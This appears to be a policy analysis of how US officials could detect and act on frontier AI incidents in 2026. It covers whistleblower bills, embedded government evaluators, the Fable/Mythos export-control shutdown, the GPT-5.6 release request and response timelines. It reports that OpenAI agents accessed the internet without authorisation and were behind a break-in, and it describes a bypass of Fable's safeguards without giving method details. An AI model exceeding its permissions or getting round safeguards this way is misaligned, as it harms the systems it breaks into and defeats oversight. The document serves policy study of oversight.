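SB 53 fills part of the gap in California. It bars retaliation against employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an infrastructure engineer who found the agents' message board by chance might not qualify.

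A bipartisan group led by Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. These definitions fit weight theft and capability jumps far better than existing law does. Whistleblowers could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still pending when IFP called on Congress to protect whistleblowers in the second half of 2026.

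The public warnings of 2026 suggest what officials might be missing. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the Accord, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's break-ins. If the report is right, staff had recognised the danger and raised it, and the public learned of this from a journalist more than two months after the break-in. Officials could have learned of those warnings without better detection technology if staff had had a reason to contact the government as well as, or instead of, their managers.

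Resignations were less informative. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", Digital Market Reports said. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it has to. Officials can learn from the resignations that well-placed people are worried and whom they might interview, but the departing employees' statements don't identify a model, a date or a failure that an agency could act on. Confidentiality agreements may be part of the reason, and a protected channel to the government would let people be more specific than they can be in public.

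### Government evaluators inside the companies

The government could also send its own staff instead of waiting for reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since the late 1970s, traditionally keeping at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The inspectors walk through the plant, attend its daily meetings and can enter the control room without notice. They supplement strict reporting rules, such as the requirement that a plant notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency.

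The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, Transformer reported in December 2026. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully automate AI research by 2028.

An evaluator with access to the alert system could have seen the June 27 warning when the engineers did and told CAISI that afternoon. That kind of access would almost eliminate the delay between a company's discovery and the government's, but there might still be a delay before anyone understood the problem. OpenAI's engineers knew their own systems and still misjudged the alert, and a government employee with less experience could have made the same mistake. A second reader would still be useful because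 they wouldn't have a test to finish.

An AI company would be harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, and its licence specifies which readings are safe. An AI company's staff can change a model several times a week, run it in data centres in different states and disagree about which score is dangerous. A nuclear inspector can see that a valve is closed, but an AI evaluator would mostly examine records and would need permission to search them freely. Nuclear operators also have a strong reason to cooperate with NRC inspectors, because the NRC licenses their plants.

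Cost is the weakest of the objections. Placing five evaluators at each of the six Accord companies would take 30 people. At the $350,000 a year that IFP estimates for a technical employee, they would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than CAISSI's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026. The industry could easily afford this, and Congress could charge the companies fees, which is how the NRC recovers most of its budget. Hiring the evaluators would be harder than funding them, because AI companies can offer far higher salaries.

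The objection about secrecy is more serious. An evaluator who learned how a company had improved its training could take that knowledge to a rival or become a target for a foreign intelligence service. An evaluator who visited several companies would be a particularly valuable target. Strict limits on what evaluators may copy, and a ban of some years on working for a competitor, would reduce the risk. Evaluators could also be denied all access to training methods, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that some of the best evidence of a capability jump is the information companies least want to share.

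Inspectors who share an office with a company's staff for years are likely to come to see things as the company does, a problem known as capture. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to another site after a fixed number of years for this reason. Rotation would help less in AI, because the field is small and people change employers quickly. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report about SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves are not evidence of misconduct, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company soon may hesitate to raise an alarm about it.

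Auditors, evaluators and employees can all be pressured in different ways, but a company would find it harder to keep a secret from all of them than from one. The Accord's auditors answer to the company's board. Evaluators would answer to the government and could also check what the auditors had told the directors. They would need somewhere to send an urgent warning, and in late 2026 CAISSI had an acting director and staff reporting informally to the White House.

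## From warning to federal action

An evaluator who finds something alarming inside an AI company still needs a senior official who can act on it. In June 2026 the federal government held back American frontier models twice, first Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These two cases are the best public evidence of how long officials take to decide and act.

### Mythos, March to June

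Officials knew about Mythos by March 29, nine days before Anthropic announced it. They had no public release to stop, because Anthropic was giving the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic started with 12 American technology and finance companies and added about 40 more after consulting federal security agencies.

Trust broke down over who else could have access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

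The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials imposed the June controls partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Officials therefore already had a response in mind when the warning about Fable arrived. A government facing the problem for the first time would probably have responded more slowly.

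General rules took much longer. Sixty-five days after the March 29 warning, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and the White House said its testing framework was complete 62 days after that.

### One day to take Fable offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was meant for the public. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable on June 9, and that officials did not object. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of the safeguards.

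| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
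| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Officials issued a legal order about a day after the warning, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. Lifting the order took 18 days.

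The warning may have reached the right people partly by luck. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned the bypass on a scheduled call about something else, and that officials suggested he tell Bessent. Fortune (2026) repeats Politico's different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, Axios reports, so officials would probably have heard about the bypass without Jassy.

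The letter barred foreign nationals from using the models anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How much the test results counted

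Officials had technical evidence from CAISI and the NSA. Transformer found that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. After Amazon's warning, the White House asked the NSA to help review the bypass. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the NSA replied that Fable's safeguards could be stripped away, and the administration then imposed the controls.

The NSA's finding that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed was a weak basis for singling it out, because Britain's AI Security Institute has beaten the safeguards of every system it has tested. Officials needed to know what an attacker would gain by bypassing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could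 do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, agreed with it. She read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. David Sacks, who advises the administration, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has not published evidence that would settle the dispute. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

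Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July. He said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that made such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's results hardly explain the shutdown. CAISI's own report is not public.

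The administration's best argument is that Anthropic could fix the problem but had declined to act quickly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that none of this would have happened if it had fixed the flaw or paused access. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

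### The request to OpenAI

After OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 and its launch plans, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to start with a small group of approved users. The government used no legal power to delay the model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

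The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the plan on June 24. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners and that the government approved access customer by customer. The administration lifted the restrictions by July 8, and OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, about two weeks after Altman told staff.

This time the government's technical work may have influenced the outcome more. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after going back and forth with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Neither side has said what the changes were. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in both the Anthropic and OpenAI decisions.

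Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one. The official was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for refusing a similar request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order's voluntary process.

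### Who would decide now

The June decisions resulted from a competition for influence among people with access to the president. Transformer names Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was apparently less influential, although he signed the letter. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

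Trump announced the SI Force on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge. International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) observes that its mission seems more about American dominance than regulation. Clayton's two jobs could help the government respond to a theft, because the official who hears from the spy agencies that a foreign state is after a model's weights also coordinates AI policy. Rosen and Covino had proposed his office as the hub for information on AI risk. But a director of national intelligence has no general power to give private companies orders.

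The other roles are spread across the government:

- The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, but that decision does not stop a release.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises on it, and his office helped to make the request to OpenAI.
- The Commerce Secretary can impose export controls on a model at once. Kessler said such a letter doesn't need the sign-offs from the State, Defense and Energy departments that are part of reviewing a licence application.

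Commerce can therefore act faster than a group that has to reach agreement first, but it can also make a mistake that another department would have caught. The published descriptions of the SI Force don't say whether Commerce has to consult Clayton before sending another letter.

### Plans, triggers and exercises

The administration has not published a plan that says who takes charge in an AI emergency or what would trigger a response. The closest thing to a public trigger is an anonymous official's remark to Axios, after the Fable order, that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. The official did not define that level, and the threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified.

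Federal exercises have concentrated on cyberattacks. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran two in 2024 with AI companies and other agencies, and used the lessons in a playbook it published in January 2025. The playbook mainly covers voluntary information sharing, such as whom to tell about an AI security incident and what to include. An exercise on those questions can speed up notification, but it doesn't show how long a cabinet secretary would take to stop a model.

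In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things.

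Such a scale could have saved hours of argument on June 12 if both sides had accepted it beforehand. Its weakness is the choice of scorer, because a developer has a strong incentive to give its own product a low score. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and to staff its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

To give the government its own experts, Rosen and Covino propose a council that it would activate when an incident crossed an agreed level of severity, and a reserve corps of specialists who already had security clearances. Specialists who still needed clearance when an emergency began would probably be too late to help, because hiring and clearance move "at the speed of bureaucracy", as Joe O'Brien puts it in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*.

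### The powers available today

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified the Defense Production Act, the export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as particularly promising sources of authority. The paper said a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need a new law. Congress has not passed one, so officials would have to use powers written for other purposes.

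| Event | What officials could try | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump in an internal model | Ask for a pause; use export controls to bar foreign staff from the model | American staff could carry on |
| Weight theft | FBI investigation and court orders; later, sanctions and chip controls | Officials have to know about it, and cannot recover a copy |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Ask the provider to act; prosecute users; impose export controls on the model | A company that could verify nationality could keep serving Americans |
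| Misuse of an open-weight model | Ask for a delay before release; afterwards, warn and help likely targets | No recall, and little influence over foreign developers |

Commerce imposed the Fable controls through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need.

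Applying export controls to a hosted model is legally doubtful. Rozenshtein argues that it is far from clear that a foreigner who uses the model over the internet is receiving an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it. Another problem, according to Harvard Law Review, is that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted people from every foreign country.

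A court might therefore have blocked the order if Anthropic had sued and refused to comply. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied with the order within hours. A company with less to lose, or more confidence in its lawyers, might refuse.

Export controls are also a poor fit for open-weight models. The rules exempt software that its owner has published widely, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that open-weight models have so far escaped licensing because nobody can contain them once they are released. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that enforcement depends on physical goods that inspectors can trace by serial number, which a stolen file of weights does not have.

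The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest after declaring a national emergency. It is better suited to sanctioning a foreign company that buys stolen weights than to ordering an American company to stop using its own model. The Defense Production Act is more useful for demanding information, as Biden did in 2023.

The government can also put pressure on AI companies as a customer. A June 6 presidential memorandum lets it end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The threat could sway a company that depends on federal contracts, but ending a contract doesn't make a model safer or stop others from using it.

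### What the three bills would change

Members of both parties disliked how the administration made the June decisions. A bipartisan group in the House asked what standards and evidence Commerce had applied, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. In August, five Democratic senators asked in a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) for a law that would set clear standards while "allowing the Government to act quickly when genuine risks arise". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that by mid-September senators had proposals for an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for a vote on either.

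Three more detailed proposals were under consideration by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing the administration's current approach. Under the Act, a slow decision would delay the product instead of leaving a dangerous model on sale. The Act would do less about a model that the company never meant to release.

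Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, since revised, would have required an outside auditor who judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). An emergency order might start with such a referral. Officials took less than 72 hours over the whole Fable decision, from Amazon's warning to the shutdown.

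The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit how fast companies' models gained new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research.

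The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would lack the inspectors who might find reasons to do so, and officials would still rely on companies, spies and calls like Jassy's. The halt power would at least be designed for AI and harder to challenge than an export-control letter.

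Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem. Regulators need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the parts that need few staff, such as a duty to report an internal capability jump. None of the proposals is likely to become law this year, and any that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

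### Would officials have enough time?

Detection counts as early enough if the four delays add up to less than the time to irreversible harm. The table uses the best public figures for each delay. An asterisk marks an assumption, including any use of Fable's timings for a different kind of event.

| Event | Time to irreversible harm | Detecting | Notifying | Deciding | Acting | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
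| Capability jump in an internal model | A few days to a few months* | 54 days | Up to 2 days | 1 day* | 5 hours* | About 57 days |
| Weight theft | 60 hours* | 20 hours* | 14 hours* | 24 hours* | 5 hours* | 63 hours |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Less than a day for the first victim | Up to 14 days | Up to 10 days | 1 day* | 5 hours* | Up to 25 days |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | 11 days | 7 days | None | 1 day* | 32 days* | 40 days |

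For the capability jump, detection time runs from May 26, when the OpenAI agents first accessed the internet without authorisation, to July 19, when the company discovered that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Detection accounts for almost the whole delay. Officials would have about a month to spare if control of a model slipped away over three months. If it took a week, they would be seven weeks late, and a faster White House response would make no difference.

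Allowing a single day for the decision may be too optimistic in this case. With Fable, officials were dealing with one product and a specific flaw, and they had already discussed a response. A report that an internal model has suddenly become much better at AI research would be vaguer, and the government has never ordered a company to stop using a model internally. If the decision took 65 days, as the executive order did after the Mythos warning, the total would rise to about four months, and deciding would account for more of that time than detecting.

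The weight-theft row uses the hypothetical case from the beginning, in which copying the weights takes 60 hours. Officials had 26 hours of warning and needed 21. If they moved at the speed of the Fable decision, they would need about 29 hours, and the thief would finish three hours before they cut the connection. If the company's security team can cut the connection itself, detection matters most. A thief who needs only two hours to copy a small version over a fast connection would finish before federal officials could act, and probably before the company could too.

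The figures for hosted models come from the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic detected it too late for the first victims but could cut it off without waiting for officials. Detection is again the longest delay, and slow notification mostly hurts organisations that the attackers have already found but the provider can't identify.

Fable is a different kind of hosted-model case because testers, not criminals, found the bypass. The model went offline about three and a half days after its release, fast enough for the government to pass a test based on timing alone. But Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to harm. Customers lost the model for more than two weeks, and if Anthropic was right about the danger, officials had acted on a false alarm. A rule that rewards only speed would encourage more decisions like that.

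For open-weight models, acting takes longest. The 11 days in the table run from the release of Kimi K3's hosted version to the planned release of its weights, and the joint American and British assessment took seven of them. Officials had no power to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the weights, so they could only help defenders prepare. The 32 days is the median time to repair flaws in firewalls and similar devices. To give defenders that long, Moonshot would have had to delay the weights by another 29 days. An American developer might agree to a delay if the White House asked, but even a two-week delay like GPT-5.6's would be less than half of what defenders needed.

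Companies can act much faster than this on their own systems. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anthropic took about four hours and 39 minutes to withdraw Fable after the letter arrived, nearly 480 times as long. The comparison favors OpenAI, because stopping a research job is much simpler than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic was still arguing with officials that afternoon.

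The 35-second count also starts only when someone gives the order to halt. OpenAI's staff had an alert about their agents on June 27, let the test continue, and took another 22 days to discover what the agents had done. In the capability-jump row, a 35-second halt would shorten the 57-day delay by less than five hours.
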